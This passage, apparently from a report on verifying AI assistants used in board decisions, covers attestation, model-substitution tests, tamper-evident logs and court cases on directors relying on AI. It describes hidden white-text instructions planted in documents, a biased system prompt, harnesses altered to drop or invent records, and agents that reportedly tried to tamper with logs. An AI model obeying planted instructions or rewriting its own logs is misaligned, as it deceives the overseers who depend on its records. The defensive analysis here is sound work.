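The digests h1 and h2 identify two PDF files, but a language model usually reads text that other software has extracted from them. Bicakci therefore records one hash of the original file and another of the extracted text, but the extraction happens outside the protected environment. If B's staff altered the extraction software to drop the valuation's note on the lawsuit, both hashes would be correct and the assistant would accurately summarise an incomplete text. The expert could catch this by running a clean copy of the software on the valuation and comparing the results. It would be simpler to extract the text inside the protected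 environment, where the report would cover the software.

Bicakci's extraction software also looks for hidden instructions, such as commands to the model in a file's metadata, and lists them in a report that becomes part of the evidence. A verifier could then learn that the purchase agreement contained an instruction in white text for the assistant to ignore the lawsuit, even if the software removed it before the assistant read the file.

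### Who runs the model

A company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it itself has every file in the configuration and can hash and archive them all. The main drawback is that the company also has physical access to the machine. Birkholz and colleagues note that someone in possession of a device can attack it in ways an outsider cannot, so a verifier may trust a machine on its own premises but not one that belongs to somebody else. A shareholder who suspects B therefore has little reason to trust a server in B's building. A rented cloud server is better because the cloud provider has no stake in the purchase.

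A trusted execution environment need not slow the model much. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 graphics processor with and without one. With it, the model produced 15% fewer words per second for a single request, which a secretary waiting for a summary would hardly notice, and 3% fewer for 64 simultaneous requests.

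In a confidential-computing service, the provider runs the model in a protected environment and gives the customer a signed report. The expert can confirm that the digest of the weights is one the provider has published, but the provider usually keeps the weights secret, so the expert cannot inspect the model or run it independently.

When a company's software sends requests to a provider's model through an ordinary closed API, it gets back text and little else. *AEX* (2026) proposes that the provider sign a receipt for each exchange. The receipt ties the request to the output, but if the provider is dishonest, it proves only that the provider signed it. It does not prove which weights produced the output or that the provider added no hidden prompt or documents.

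Jin and colleagues used a mixed arrangement, running an AI agent in a protected environment at Amazon while its model, GPT-5.1, stayed behind an outside API. The measured code fixed what the agent sent and where, and the designers note that certificate checks could show that the agent had reached the genuine service. Responses and safety checks took 34% longer on average. The server cost 18.5 times as much as an ordinary one, but still only 19 cents an hour.

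For most boards, this is probably the best trade-off available. B's staff are the people most likely to tamper with the summary, and they control the system prompt, documents and tools, all of which the protected environment can cover. The model's provider controls the rest and has little reason to care whether the company buys a supplier. The design needs one change. Jin and colleagues let developers keep their agent, including its system prompt, private and unmeasured, so a board would have to move the system prompt into the measured part.

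### What the major providers offered in 2026

Closed models from the largest providers came with much weaker evidence. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and, in less detail, Amazon's Bedrock as of 22 May 2026. None of the four offered attestation of the model through its ordinary API. Google sold confidential virtual machines and an attestation service, and Amazon sold protected environments called Nitro Enclaves, but neither company used these to cover calls to its hosted models. Ansari found no documentation of confidential inference from Anthropic or OpenAI, and no provider issued a certificate tying each output to its input, weights and environment.

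Ansari left out Microsoft's Azure because its OpenAI service largely repackages OpenAI's models with extra corporate controls, but the omission matters for attestation. Bicakci describes an Azure service that runs a language model in a protected virtual machine and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, runtime and system prompt. This is close to what a board would need, although a company should check which models the service covers. Bicakci also mentions Anthropic's report on a technical approach to confidential inference, which Jin and colleagues date to June 2025. The report is consistent with Ansari's finding because it describes a design rather than a product that a company can buy.

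Anthropic does sign the blocks of reasoning that its models produce before answering, and Google signs both reasoning and tool calls. When a customer's software sends this material back with the next request, the provider can check that nobody has altered it. One Gemini model rejects the request if a required signature is missing. These signatures help the provider keep a conversation intact, but Ansari distinguishes them from evidence that a third party can verify. They also cover the steps leading to the summary, whereas the shareholder's complaint is about the summary itself.

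All four providers offer citations that link an answer to its sources. The model generates these citations, and no provider secures them cryptographically. A citation to page 12 of the valuation is useful to a director who reads that page, but it doesn't prove that the assistant used it.

Ansari estimates that attested inference could reach providers' ordinary services in two to three years, and attributes the delay to product decisions rather than missing technology. Ansari estimates five to ten years for a certificate on each output. That may be too pessimistic, because once a provider attests its inference program, the program can add a hash of each output to the report, as Jin and colleagues' program does. Zero-knowledge proofs would show mathematically that a particular model produced a particular output, without the need to trust a chip maker, but both Ansari and Bicakci judge them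 far too slow for today's large models.

### Testing a closed model from the outside

Without attestation, a customer can still send questions to an API and check whether the answers resemble those of the advertised model. Cai and colleagues tested how well this works when a provider secretly substitutes a cheaper model. They focused on quantised models, copies that store each weight with fewer bits to save memory and money.

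Asking a model to identify itself was nearly useless. The answers gave the model's family and developer but rarely the correct size or precision, and they often changed when a system prompt said the model was Llama. Classifiers trained on 10,000 outputs from each version did no better than chance at distinguishing quantised models from the originals. On a standard test of general knowledge, the full Llama 3 70B model scored 78.2% and a quantised copy scored 77.8%, a difference too small to help an auditor with a limited budget much.

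The researchers also compared the statistical distribution of the API's outputs with the genuine model's. For smaller models, this test caught a complete switch to the quantised version less than 20% of the time. It worked better on a larger model, but when the provider sent only a fifth of requests to the quantised version, detection fell to about 5%, the false-alarm rate the test allowed. Comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to each word gives a stronger signal, but auditors need their own copy of the model, and many providers reveal few or none of these probabilities.

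Later tests have done better. *KBF* (2026) tests services with questions near the limit of a model's knowledge, where a cheaper model tends to answer differently. Across 16 commercial services, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a seller money. It raised no false alarm in 16 honest comparisons, but that is too few to show that false alarms are rare. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) covers 16 models and also estimates what share of requests a reseller diverts to another model. Resellers merit testing because earlier measurement studies cited in *KBF* found deceptive claims about models in "shadow APIs", which resell access indirectly.

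These tests evaluate a service over many requests, not the single summary the shareholder is asking about. A vendor who changed the model only for that summary could pass them the following week. Two years later, the original model may no longer be available to test.

They may also ignore changes to the system prompt, which matter most here. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, treats different default system prompts as legitimate variations that should not raise an alarm. That makes sense for a customer who wants to know whether a provider is cheating on price. In the board's case, the model could be exactly the one advertised while the system prompt instructs it to play down the lawsuit.

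### Attaching an audit result to the assistant

Knowing that the approved model ran is more useful if someone has tested that model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for an auditor to test a model without seeing its weights and without showing its owner the test questions. Each side sends its encrypted files to a protected environment, which runs the test and signs a report linking the score to digests of the model and the test. The report goes into a public log. When somebody later uses the model, a second report links the model, the prompt, the response and the score.

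The prototype ran a small quantised Llama model on ordinary processors because the protected environment could not use a graphics processor. It produced 1.84 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, compared with 202 for the unprotected model on a graphics processor. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the unprotected graphics processor. The paper's introduction puts the increase at 21.7 times, but that figure matches the cost on an unprotected ordinary processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics processors that support confidential computing to cut the overhead to as little as five times, and Cai and colleagues' measurements on such a processor suggest that it could be much smaller.

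The protected model answered 51.4% of general knowledge questions correctly and the full-precision version 58.9%. Quantisation probably explains most of the gap, since the same quantised model scored 52.6% and 48.6% in two runs outside the protected environment.

*Attestable Audit* (2026), a later proposal with a similar name, applies the idea to models with secret weights that run on an open-source server. The server hashes the weights, and a certificate links the hash to a tested property, such as how well the model resists hidden instructions. This could reassure a board that relies on a closed model to read contracts sent by the other side of a deal.

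An auditor could give the assistant 200 invented board packs, each with a serious problem in the annexes, and count how many summaries mention the problem. This would be more useful than a general knowledge score, which has little bearing on board papers. The auditor should run the test with the company's actual system prompt. A model that reports 95% of the problems under neutral instructions might report far fewer after B's staff tell it that lawsuits are routine, even though the digest of its weights would be the same.

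### Who vouches for the reference values

If B's staff supply the reference values for an attestation, they can list the digest of the biased system prompt as the expected one, and the assistant will pass. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* makes the general point that attestation proves which code is running, not that the code is harmless. A measurement identifies good code only if someone has audited the source and anyone who compiles it gets the same bytes.

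People can't read a model's weights as they can source code, so a digest of the weights can show only that the company used the same model that the provider published or the auditor tested. The system prompt is much easier to check because it is ordinary text, often no longer than a few pages. The board could read and approve it once a year, record its digest in a resolution and give each director a copy. B's staff could still change the prompt, but they couldn't change the board's record of the approved version.

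Updates make this harder because a security patch changes the software's measurement, and a verifier with an outdated list will then reject a legitimate assistant. If the list keeps every past version, the verifier will accept software with known flaws. *RFC 9334* allows a set of acceptable values, and somebody independent of B should decide when to add or remove each one.

The company should also keep the raw evidence, the chip maker's certificates and the reference values from the day of the summary, because a pass result from a vendor's checking service may mean little once the service has closed. The reference list of *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) shows that two proposed common formats for verifiers' results were still drafts in May 2026.

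### When the hardware is in doubt

Physical attacks published in 2025 weakened trust in several processor families that support attestation. An attacker who obtains a machine's signing key can sign false reports. Before relying on a report, a verifier should check whether the processor had known weaknesses at the time and who had physical access to it.

Timestamping each report promptly limits the damage from later attacks, because someone who extracts a key in 2029 could not get a 2026 timestamp for a forged report. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same steps on hardware from several makers so that each party can choose which report to trust. But an attacker who broke any one of these systems could expose the confidential files.

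Attestation still has some value to a board despite these weaknesses, because attacking a processor in a cloud company's data center is much harder than adding a sentence to a system prompt that nobody checks.

### One configuration, many summaries

The expert usually could not verify the summary by running the same assistant on the same papers, as Cai and colleagues' results show. They set two open models always to choose the most likely next word, which should remove the randomness, and compared the output of various API services with that of their own copies. Across 100 requests, the texts never matched exactly. Small differences in how graphics processors and software do the arithmetic can change one word, which then changes the text that follows.

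The signed report therefore has to tie the configuration to the summary when the summary is generated, because nobody can reliably recreate it later. B's staff could still run the assistant repeatedly and choose the summary they prefer. If one in ten summaries omits the lawsuit by chance, 20 runs have about an 88% chance of producing at least one that omits it, and the signed report for that summary will verify. A counter in the signed report that rises with every request would show that other summaries existed.

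If the company has kept the whole configuration, the expert can still learn something by rerunning the assistant to generate 500 summaries and counting how many omit the lawsuit. If half omit it, that would suggest the assistant is weak. If only one does, the expert would have reason to ask how often B's staff ran it.

### A properly attested assistant can still mislead

Jin and colleagues used attestation to prove that a guardrail, a program that checks an AI agent's messages for harmful content, had run. One of their guardrails caught only 54% of the unsafe cases in their test, and attesting it did not make it catch more. They warn that a financial news agent could show a valid proof while giving its users false advice. Bicakci likewise says attestation "does not certify that the model made a good decision".

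The same is true of the AI summary that understated the allowance for the lawsuit by a factor of ten. A signed report could have tied the wrong figure to the approved model, the neutral system prompt and the correct valuation. This would have been good evidence that B's staff had not tampered with the assistant, but the figure would still have been wrong.

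## Missing records and dishonest record keepers

A signed report about the company's AI assistant gives a verifier no information about any other assistant whose use nobody recorded. B's staff could ask a different chatbot which arguments would persuade C, use them in a phone call and leave the chatbot out of the log. The history would then be incomplete even though every record in the bundle was true. Lineage records and attestation reports cover only events that somebody chose to record, so a verifier needs a separate test for completeness.

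### How a hash chain exposes a changed entry

In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it. Suppose the company's log of the purchase has four entries:

```
e1: assistant writes summary h3        c1 = H(e1)
e2: C sends correction h7              c2 = H(c1 ‖ e2)
e3: secretary issues resolution h4     c3 = H(c2 ‖ e3)
e4: board votes 4 to 1 for h4          c4 = H(c3 ‖ e4)
```

After the purchase goes badly, B's staff delete e2 because it shows that C warned about the lawsuit. Now e3 follows e1, so its hash becomes H(c1 ‖ e3) instead of c3, and the last hash no longer equals c4. A shareholder who received c4 on the day of the vote can recompute the chain and detect the deletion. If nobody outside the company has c4, B's staff can recompute the later hashes and pass off the three-entry chain as the original.

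*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that the software detected all 500 attempts to tamper with ten-entry logs by changing a field, deleting the middle entry, swapping entries or forging hashes. But the attacker lacked the secret key used to compute each hash, which a company that keeps its own log has. None of the attempts removed entries from the end of a log. Doing so leaves a shorter chain that still passes verification unless an outsider knows how long the log was.

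The cryptographers Schneier and Kelsey devised a partial defence, in which software changes a log's key as the log grows and destroys the old keys. An intruder who takes over the machine in June therefore cannot secretly alter the entries from February. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording what AI agents do, lists this scheme among its forerunners. The scheme would protect an honest secretary's entries from a dishonest successor, but a secretary who was already dishonest in February could have kept a copy of the first key and used it to alter the records undetected.

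### An event that nobody recorded

Suppose instead that nobody enters C's correction in the log. The company hashes the other three entries and sends the last hash to outsiders that evening. The chain verifies because nobody has to change anything later, and it is identical to the chain the company would have if C had never written the correction.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves this observation. A history in which every event was recorded and one in which an event was omitted can leave the same company records, so any rule that judges completeness from those records alone must give the same answer for both. "Complete" would be wrong in one case and "incomplete" in the other, so the only safe answer is "undecidable". Signatures, hash chains and outside copies of the hashes do not help, because an omitted event changes none of them.

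A claim that the log is complete is much easier to disprove than to support. If the shareholder obtains one genuine email containing an AI-written summary that should be in the log but isn't, the log is incomplete. Supporting the claim requires a record that the company does not write and that would have shown any event missing from the log.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (*Hearsay*, 2026) tested what happens when the record keeper is dishonest from the start. They studied harnesses, the programs that pass messages between a language model and its tools and record what happened. They made one harness omit a model's reply from its record in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The harness's hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

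Records can also be incomplete by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model asks for several, SWE-agent rejects the reply and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. With one model, it dropped replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs.

Reading the records closely did not reveal what was missing. Dai and colleagues asked two language models whether records from the tampered harness were faithful. One model rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. The other rejected 8 of the 14, but also 11 of 14 faithful ones. A court expert with only the company's log would probably struggle too, because a clean omission leaves no sign in the log.

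### Who assigns the numbers

Banks print numbers on cheques so that an auditor can notice when one is missing. An AI assistant's provider can similarly number every request from the company's account. If the company's log contains requests 41, 42 and 44, the verifier can ask for number 43. But if the secretary numbers the entries after deciding which to keep, the log will run from 41 to 43 without a gap. The verifier also needs the provider's final count, because dropping requests from the end of the log leaves no gap either.

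*HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating AI agents, has separate programs record and number each model use, tool call, message between agents, memory change and delegated task. Each channel has its own sequence, so a missing record leaves a visible gap. However, this works only for channels that pass through these programs. If B's staff open an account with another provider, the company's log will have no gap.

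### Showing two verifiers different logs

Outside copies of the last hash help only if everyone has the same one. The company could keep two logs of the purchase, both of which would verify. It could show the shareholder the log with C's correction, to prove that the directors knew about the larger lawsuit figure, and show the log without the correction to the bank financing the deal. Engineers call this a split view.

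The best model for preventing split views comes from the web. Browsers use certificates to confirm that a key belongs to a particular website. Certificate Transparency puts these certificates in public logs, so that a website's owner can spot one that somebody issued wrongly. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, specify each log as a Merkle tree whose operator regularly signs its size and root. Anyone with the root for four entries can check that a log of seven still begins with the same four:

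```
root of entries 1 to 4:    k
hash of entries 5 to 7:    l
root of entries 1 to 7:    H(k ‖ l)
```

The log supplies l, and the verifier combines it with k. If the result equals the new root, nobody has changed the first four entries. For a log of 1,000 entries, a proof of this kind needs at most 11 hashes.

The proof lets a verifier compare what it saw earlier with what it sees now. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log can show inconsistent versions to different clients. Clients could expose this by comparing roots with each other, which is called gossip, but the specification doesn't define how. In *Think Global, Act Local*, Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020) considered the few gossip protocols available at the time to be unsuitable for near-term use.

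Outside witnesses are more practical. transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing* (2025) describes witnesses that confirm a log has only had entries added, then countersign its latest state. An honest witness will not sign two conflicting versions. Under the *tlog cosignature* specification, a verifier can require signatures from a quorum of witnesses before trusting the log.

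A quorum that is too small can let a log get signatures for two conflicting versions. On the mailing list of Sigsum, a transparency-log project, Rasmus (2025) describes an attack on a rule that requires eight signatures. The log shows one version to seven honest witnesses and the other to seven different honest witnesses. One compromised witness signs both, so each version gets eight signatures. If there are n witnesses and the rule requires q signatures, at least 2q − n witnesses must sign both versions for the attack to work. At a company with five witnesses, an attacker needs to compromise one witness if the rule requires three signatures and three witnesses if it requires four.

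A cheaper option is for the secretary to email every director the latest hash after each meeting. E, who voted against the purchase, has a good reason to keep a copy.

Witnesses show that everyone sees the same log, but they cannot detect records the company never entered. Certificate Transparency encourages complete logging because browsers can reject certificates that are not in a log, so website owners want theirs logged. Similarly, a bank could refuse to lend on a resolution that is missing from the company's log. This would not work for a chatbot's advice, which is just as useful to B if nobody logs it.

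### The black-box architecture

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* proposes the equivalent of a flight recorder for AI agents. Under this scheme, when D answers an approval request, software captures the request and the answer, puts them in canonical form, hashes them and records the digest outside the company's control. It then issues a certificate linking the digest to the event type, time and system involved, so that an auditor can later check the company's stored copy.

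The design separates artefact integrity from authentic capture. A record has integrity if it still matches the digest the company anchored, and its capture is authentic if it came from the real event. If B's staff control the capture software, they can suppress the assistant's real output and anchor a harmless substitute, and the certificate will still be valid.

The proposal suggests controls such as signing each record at its source, dividing the work among different people and monitoring the recording system independently. The architecture also allows several people to share control of the anchoring key, though this adds little if one compromised department manages all the shares. The proposal includes no empirical evaluation of security or performance, so it does not show how often these sensible precautions would catch a substituted record. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a similar design,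 explicitly excludes completeness from its goals and protects only the events that reach the recorder.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents tried to tamper with logs in the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A log is weak evidence if the system it describes can rewrite it. The board's assistant should therefore immediately send a record of each event to a separate account that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to existing ones. The company's IT department could run this account and keep the assistant out, but IT staff may report to B, so the audit firm would be a better choice.

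### Receipts from the other side

Dai and colleagues also tested a second record, a ledger outside the harness that logged the messages between the harness and the model. They compared it with the harness's own record to find omissions, which appeared only in the ledger, and inventions, which appeared only in the harness's record. On runs with a new model, under rules fixed in advance, this comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The model provider's stored copies of the calls matched the ledger exactly. This is encouraging for boards because a verifier could use the provider's history as the second record, if the provider has kept it and supplies it directly.

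Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes making such records routine. In his protocol, Sello, the service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt for it. If the assistant asks an outside data service about the supplier's lawsuits, the process works like this:

1. The assistant sends its request with an access token that contains the company's public encryption key.
2. The service answers and writes a receipt with the time, the result and hashes of the request and response.
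3. The service encrypts the receipt for the company, signs it and publishes it in a log that outside witnesses countersign.
4. The company later searches the log using the hash of its token, checks the signatures and decrypts the receipts.

B's staff cannot forge a receipt without the service's key. Receipts take little computing time. On a laptop, creating one took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took about 0.28, not counting network delays.

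The protocol is meant to protect an agent's owner from a faulty agent or a dishonest operator. In the shareholder's lawsuit, however, the owner is the company, which could refuse to decrypt the receipts or claim to have lost the key. Figuera suggests that a service could also encrypt receipts for a regulator. A board could have them encrypted for its audit firm instead.

B's staff can avoid receipts by using a service that does not issue them. The log then looks as if they had done nothing. Figuera sketches a partial answer in which chosen services issue "heartbeat" receipts at regular intervals, so that a missing receipt suggests somebody is blocking them. Heartbeats would not reveal that staff had used a service outside the scheme.

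A log's operator may return only some of the receipts that match a search. If 20 match and the operator returns ten, all ten will be genuine and will verify, so verification won't reveal the omission. The company can guard against this by downloading the whole log or by having services publish to several independent logs. The problem is theoretical for now, because Figuera puts Sello's adoption in 2026 at zero and says that services have no incentive to issue receipts.

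### Claiming that a register is complete

A company can also state publicly what its records cover. Reilly (2026), in *Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records*, a draft internet specification, describes a register of the AI systems that an organisation uses. The organisation periodically signs a "Register Completeness Attestation". For the board, it might look like this:

```
scope:               AI systems used to prepare for or
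                     record board meetings
discovery method:    expense claims, network traffic,
                     sign-in records
discovery period:    1 January to 31 March
known gaps:          directors' own phones and home networks
systems registered:  3, with the hash of the latest entry
attesting role:      company secretary
```

Reilly acknowledges that this does not detect omissions. But if the shareholder finds a fourth system within the scope, the company can't say that it never promised a full list. An organisation may also rely only on self-reports, as long as it says so. Reilly advises verifiers to treat self-reports as weak evidence and compare the register with independent sources.

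To make the claim true, the company has to look for AI systems in several ways, because each method misses some of them. Expense claims would show a chatbot subscription that B's staff bought, network traffic could show a free chatbot used in the office, and sign-in records would show tools that people opened with a company account. None of these would find D's free account on a personal phone at home. The company could honestly remove the "known gaps" line only if it inspected the directors' own devices and accounts, and even then D could borrow somebody else's tablet. An attestation that admits this gap is more believable than one that lists no gaps.

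The register is also less detailed than a board might expect, because it lists systems rather than requests. The assistant has one entry whether it wrote three summaries or 300. Reilly forbids any record of AI use by an identifiable person, because an inventory of systems could easily turn into surveillance of employees. On a board of only five directors, an entry about "a director's chatbot" comes close to identifying someone. A company that wants to record directors' private AI use therefore needs a separate record, with its own rules about notice and access.

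### A private chatbot before a perfect vote

On Sunday night, D photographs six pages of the valuation with a personal phone and asks a consumer chatbot whether to support the purchase. The chatbot misreads the allowance for the lawsuit and recommends voting yes. D deletes the conversation. On Tuesday, D opens the resolution in the board portal, reads it, confirms with a fingerprint and votes for it.

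The verifier's software confirms that the resolution matches h4 and the board pack matches R. The lineage records are consistent, and D's signature verifies with the "user verified" flag set. The attestation report lists the approved model and system prompt. The log's numbers have no gaps, and enough witnesses have countersigned it. All these results are correct, because D did vote and the company's assistant did write the summary. The company could have the same records if D had spent Sunday night studying the valuation alone.

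So the premise that the history is complete is false, and no check on the bundle can reveal this. The phone or the chatbot's provider may still have traces of the conversation, but the verifier would need D's cooperation or a court order to see them. Receiver-signed receipts would not help much here, because the provider would encrypt the receipt for D, who owns the account.

The surveys of directors and secretaries suggest that this situation may be common. If each of the five directors independently had a 20% chance of consulting an unrecorded chatbot before a meeting, the chance that none of them did would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

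### What the partial remedies cost

Signed declarations are the easiest remedy. Before voting, each director lists the AI tools they used on the decision, or states that they used none, and signs the answer together with h4. This takes about a minute. The signature cannot detect a lie, but it records who lied and when, and a director may hesitate to sign something that the phone's history could later contradict.

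The form has to define "AI tool", because a director may not count the AI-written answer above search results as one. The form puts honest directors at a disadvantage, since an opposing lawyer can question them about the tools they listed. Directors will probably answer more truthfully if the form is worded to treat AI use as normal. After a dozen meetings, some directors will tick "none" without thinking.

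A company can prevent some private use of chatbots by controlling directors' devices, instead of just asking directors about it. It could give each director a tablet that displays the board pack but blocks copying and outside chatbots. This would stop D from pasting the valuation into a chatbot but not from photographing it. Tablets for five directors cost little, although someone on four boards might have to carry four. Monitoring is a bigger concern, because IT staff who report to B could see which pages E studies before opposing B's deal. If the company uses tablets, an outside firm should run them. Directors also need an approved AI assistant that B's staff cannot monitor, or they may go back to using chatbots on their phones.

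Checking a log against an independent list of expected events works best for official steps. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* suggests checking that every expected event is in the log, but only where an independent source defines what to expect. The company's constitution and the agenda can show that each resolution needs a notice, a board pack, and a vote or recorded absence for each director. The AI provider's bill can show how many requests to expect. If the provider charged for 23 requests and the log contains 20, the secretary has to account for the other three, which may just be automatic retries.

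The main burden is on someone outside the secretary's office, who has to spend time comparing the lists and following up on false alarms. That person would still not find D's conversation, because nobody else knew to expect it.

The company can narrow its claim so that a verifier can test it. Zhao recommends settling the policy, the period, the records and who writes them before anyone examines the evidence. For the purchase, the company could claim that its log contains every request made through its own assistant between the day the board pack went out and the vote, and use the provider's count as the independent record. It should list the directors' declarations about other AI tools separately, as unverified statements.

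## Whether a recorded approval shows human judgement

Suppose that A and D both vote for the $40 million purchase. A spent Sunday with the agreement and the valuation, rang the company's lawyers about the lawsuit and decided that the price was still fair. D opened the board portal on Tuesday, scrolled past the papers and pressed the button. Their approval records look like this:

```
                  A                 D
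resolution        h4                h4
vote              for               for
user verified     yes               yes
signed at         Tuesday 10:14     Tuesday 10:14
signature         valid             valid
```

The records differ only in the directors' names and keys, the random values and the signatures computed from them. A liveness tag would not distinguish them, since A-Tag's designers say that a tag does not show that anyone reviewed the file. A's careful reading does not show in the record because A agreed with the text and so made no changes.

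The premise that the approvals expressed the directors' own judgement is true of A but false of D. If the valuation had put the supplier at half the purchase price, A would have voted against the purchase, while D would still have approved it. This suggests a working test: a director exercised judgement if a good enough reason against the purchase would probably have changed their vote. A can pass this test while relying heavily on lawyers or an AI-written summary. But a signature records only how a director voted on this deal, so it cannot show how they would have voted on another.

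D's vote still counts, and the supplier's owner can normally rely on it. The difference between A and D matters to the shareholder who thinks the price was too high, and the law gives that shareholder some help.

### What Delaware asks of directors

Section 141 of Delaware's General Corporation Law requires every director to be a natural person, so an AI cannot hold one of the five seats. Delaware courts have also long held that directors cannot vote by proxy. If D lets an AI agent decide how to vote on D's behalf, D is arguably trying to delegate a decision that D could not delegate to another person.

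Directors may delegate much of their other work. In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), the Delaware Supreme Court treated an informed decision to delegate a task as itself an exercise of business judgement. But directors may not give up their core duty to direct the company. A board can therefore let an assistant compare the purchase agreement with a standard contract, but it probably could not resolve in January to buy any supplier that the assistant later rates highly.

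The same section protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on reports from its officers, employees, committees and carefully chosen outside experts. It does not list AI assistants, but if B's staff present the AI-written summary as their own report, a director could claim to have relied on the staff. This would not help D, who never opened the valuation and so cannot have relied on it. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the Delaware Supreme Court said that a shareholder can defeat the protection by showing that the directors did not in fact rely on the expert.

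If a shareholder sues, the court starts from the business judgment rule, a presumption that the directors informed themselves and acted in good faith for the company's benefit. Unless the shareholder rebuts that presumption, the court will not consider whether the decision was sensible. The directors of Trans Union lost this protection in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). They had approved the company's sale at a two-hour meeting without reading the merger agreement, relying largely on a 20-minute oral presentation by the chief executive. The Delaware Supreme Court found them grossly negligent. Cryptographic proof that humans had voted would have made no difference, because nobody doubted that they had.

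### ASIC v Bekier and the conscious decision

Australian law puts more of the burden on the director. In *ASIC v Bekier*, decided in March 2026, the regulator sued former executives and directors of Star Entertainment over their handling of money laundering and criminal activity at one of its casinos. The court found that the former chief executive, Matthias Bekier, and the former chief legal officer, Paula Martin, had breached their duties, but it cleared all seven non-executive directors (ASIC, *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties*, 2026). *ASIC and The Star* (Hanrahan, 2026) notes that the regulator proved four of its seven allegations against Bekier.

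Bekier invoked Australia's version of the business judgment rule to defend his handling of Suncity, a company that brought high-spending gamblers to the casino. Ashurst's *When Management Fails the Board* explains that Justice Michael Lee rejected this defence because there was no evidence that Bekier had made a conscious decision about Suncity. The rule can protect a decision to do nothing, but not neglect of a matter. New Zealand's Supreme Court has also held that a director must consciously turn their mind to the matter, according to Bell Gully's *Directors' duties*.

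D's signature is good evidence that D decided to press the button, but much weaker evidence that D considered the lawsuit or the price. In Australia, a director who claims the protection of the business judgment rule has to prove its elements (both sides in *Bekier* accepted this), whereas in Delaware the shareholder has to overcome a presumption in the director's favour. A record that shows only the approval could therefore be enough to protect D in Delaware but not in Australia.

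The non-executive directors won, although the minutes did not show them "actively pressing management with difficult questions" and Lee criticised them for this. Ashurst point out that non-executives may rely on management unless they have reason to doubt its honesty or competence, and Star's executives had kept important information from the board. The regulator had to prove its case from the documents because the directors chose not to testify. Minutes that record no questions are therefore some evidence of passivity, but they may not prove a breach on their own.

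Star's board packs ran to hundreds of pages and sometimes arrived minutes before the meeting. *AI and board reporting*, from AICD, Australia's professional body for directors, reports Lee's view that directors cope by reading what looks central, skimming the rest and assuming that somebody would have highlighted anything alarming. Lee thought AI could help with the overload if boards used it openly and under a formal policy. AAP's *Warning to boards as ex-Star boss raked over the coals* quotes him as saying that technology "may assist comprehension, but it cannot displace judgment".

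These remarks apply directly to boards, but they did not decide the case, and another court could take a different view. No director lost the case for reading an AI summary. *The role of AI in corporate governance* (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) describes the case as the first in Australia to address AI in a board setting, and concludes from it that the duty of care is personal, so a director cannot delegate it to software.

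It is uncertain how Australia's other protections for directors would apply. The Corporations Act presumes that relying on certain people's advice is reasonable if the director acted in good faith and independently assessed the advice. In his lecture *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Bell (2026), the Chief Justice of New South Wales, asks whether relying on AI would qualify, whether the statutory protection for delegation would cover tasks given to AI, and whether a board should keep its prompt history. He mostly declines to answer such questions because they may come before him in court. Better Boards, summarising the lecture, reports that several protections may be unavailable once AI has played a prominent part in a decision. Even if AI advice qualifies, D would fail the independent assessment requirement because D did not assess the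 advice.

### People who followed ChatGPT's plan

In two other cases from 2026, people relied on an AI for far more than a summary. In *WLLHLL Holdings v Drebber*, also reported as *In the matter of Lanmar (No 2)*, an Australian company had three equal shareholders. Two of them, Drebber and O'Connor, were also directors and wanted to remove the third, Landes. They asked ChatGPT, rather than a lawyer, how to do it. *AI in the boardroom* (Neely, 2026) reports that ChatGPT treated Landes as an underperforming employee and cited a clause that did not exist in the company's constitution. Landes replied in writing that he was a director, not an employee, but the pair carried on.

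Justice Ashley Black wrote that ChatGPT "did not prove to be a prudent choice of adviser", according to The Lawyer Mag's *NSW Supreme Court orders Lanmar directors to sell firm*. He found that the two had oppressed Landes, a wrong against a shareholder under section 232 of the Corporations Act. Cole and Cooper, in *When artificial intelligence and the law collide*, date the decision to 10 July 2026 and warn that such a dispute can lead to a forced sale.

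In the other case, *Fortis Advisors v Krafton*, from Delaware, the video game publisher Krafton had agreed to pay up to $250 million more for a studio it had bought if the studio's games sold well. Bell recounts that Krafton's chief executive came to think this was a bad deal and asked the company's lawyers for a way out. They warned him that dismissing the studio's key employees would not remove the obligation and could lead to a lawsuit. He then turned to ChatGPT, followed nearly all its recommendations and dismissed the employees anyway. The court held that the dismissals broke the agreement.

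In both *Drebber*, a dispute in a small private company, and *Krafton*, a case about a contract, the plans came largely from ChatGPT, yet the courts held the people and companies that carried them out responsible. A decision heavily influenced by an AI is still not the AI's decision, at least when somebody wanted a result and asked the AI how to get it. Neither case involved a board that approved a proposal after reading an AI summary, and neither court had to consider the harder case of a director who wants nothing in particular and presses "approve" because the summary recommends it.

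Neely concludes from *Bekier* and *Drebber* that the danger for directors comes from the record rather than the AI tool, and that a stranger reading the minutes should be able to tell the AI's analysis from the directors' own reasoning. The advice is sensible, but *Bekier* only partly supports it, because the non-executive directors won even though the minutes showed little reasoning of any kind.

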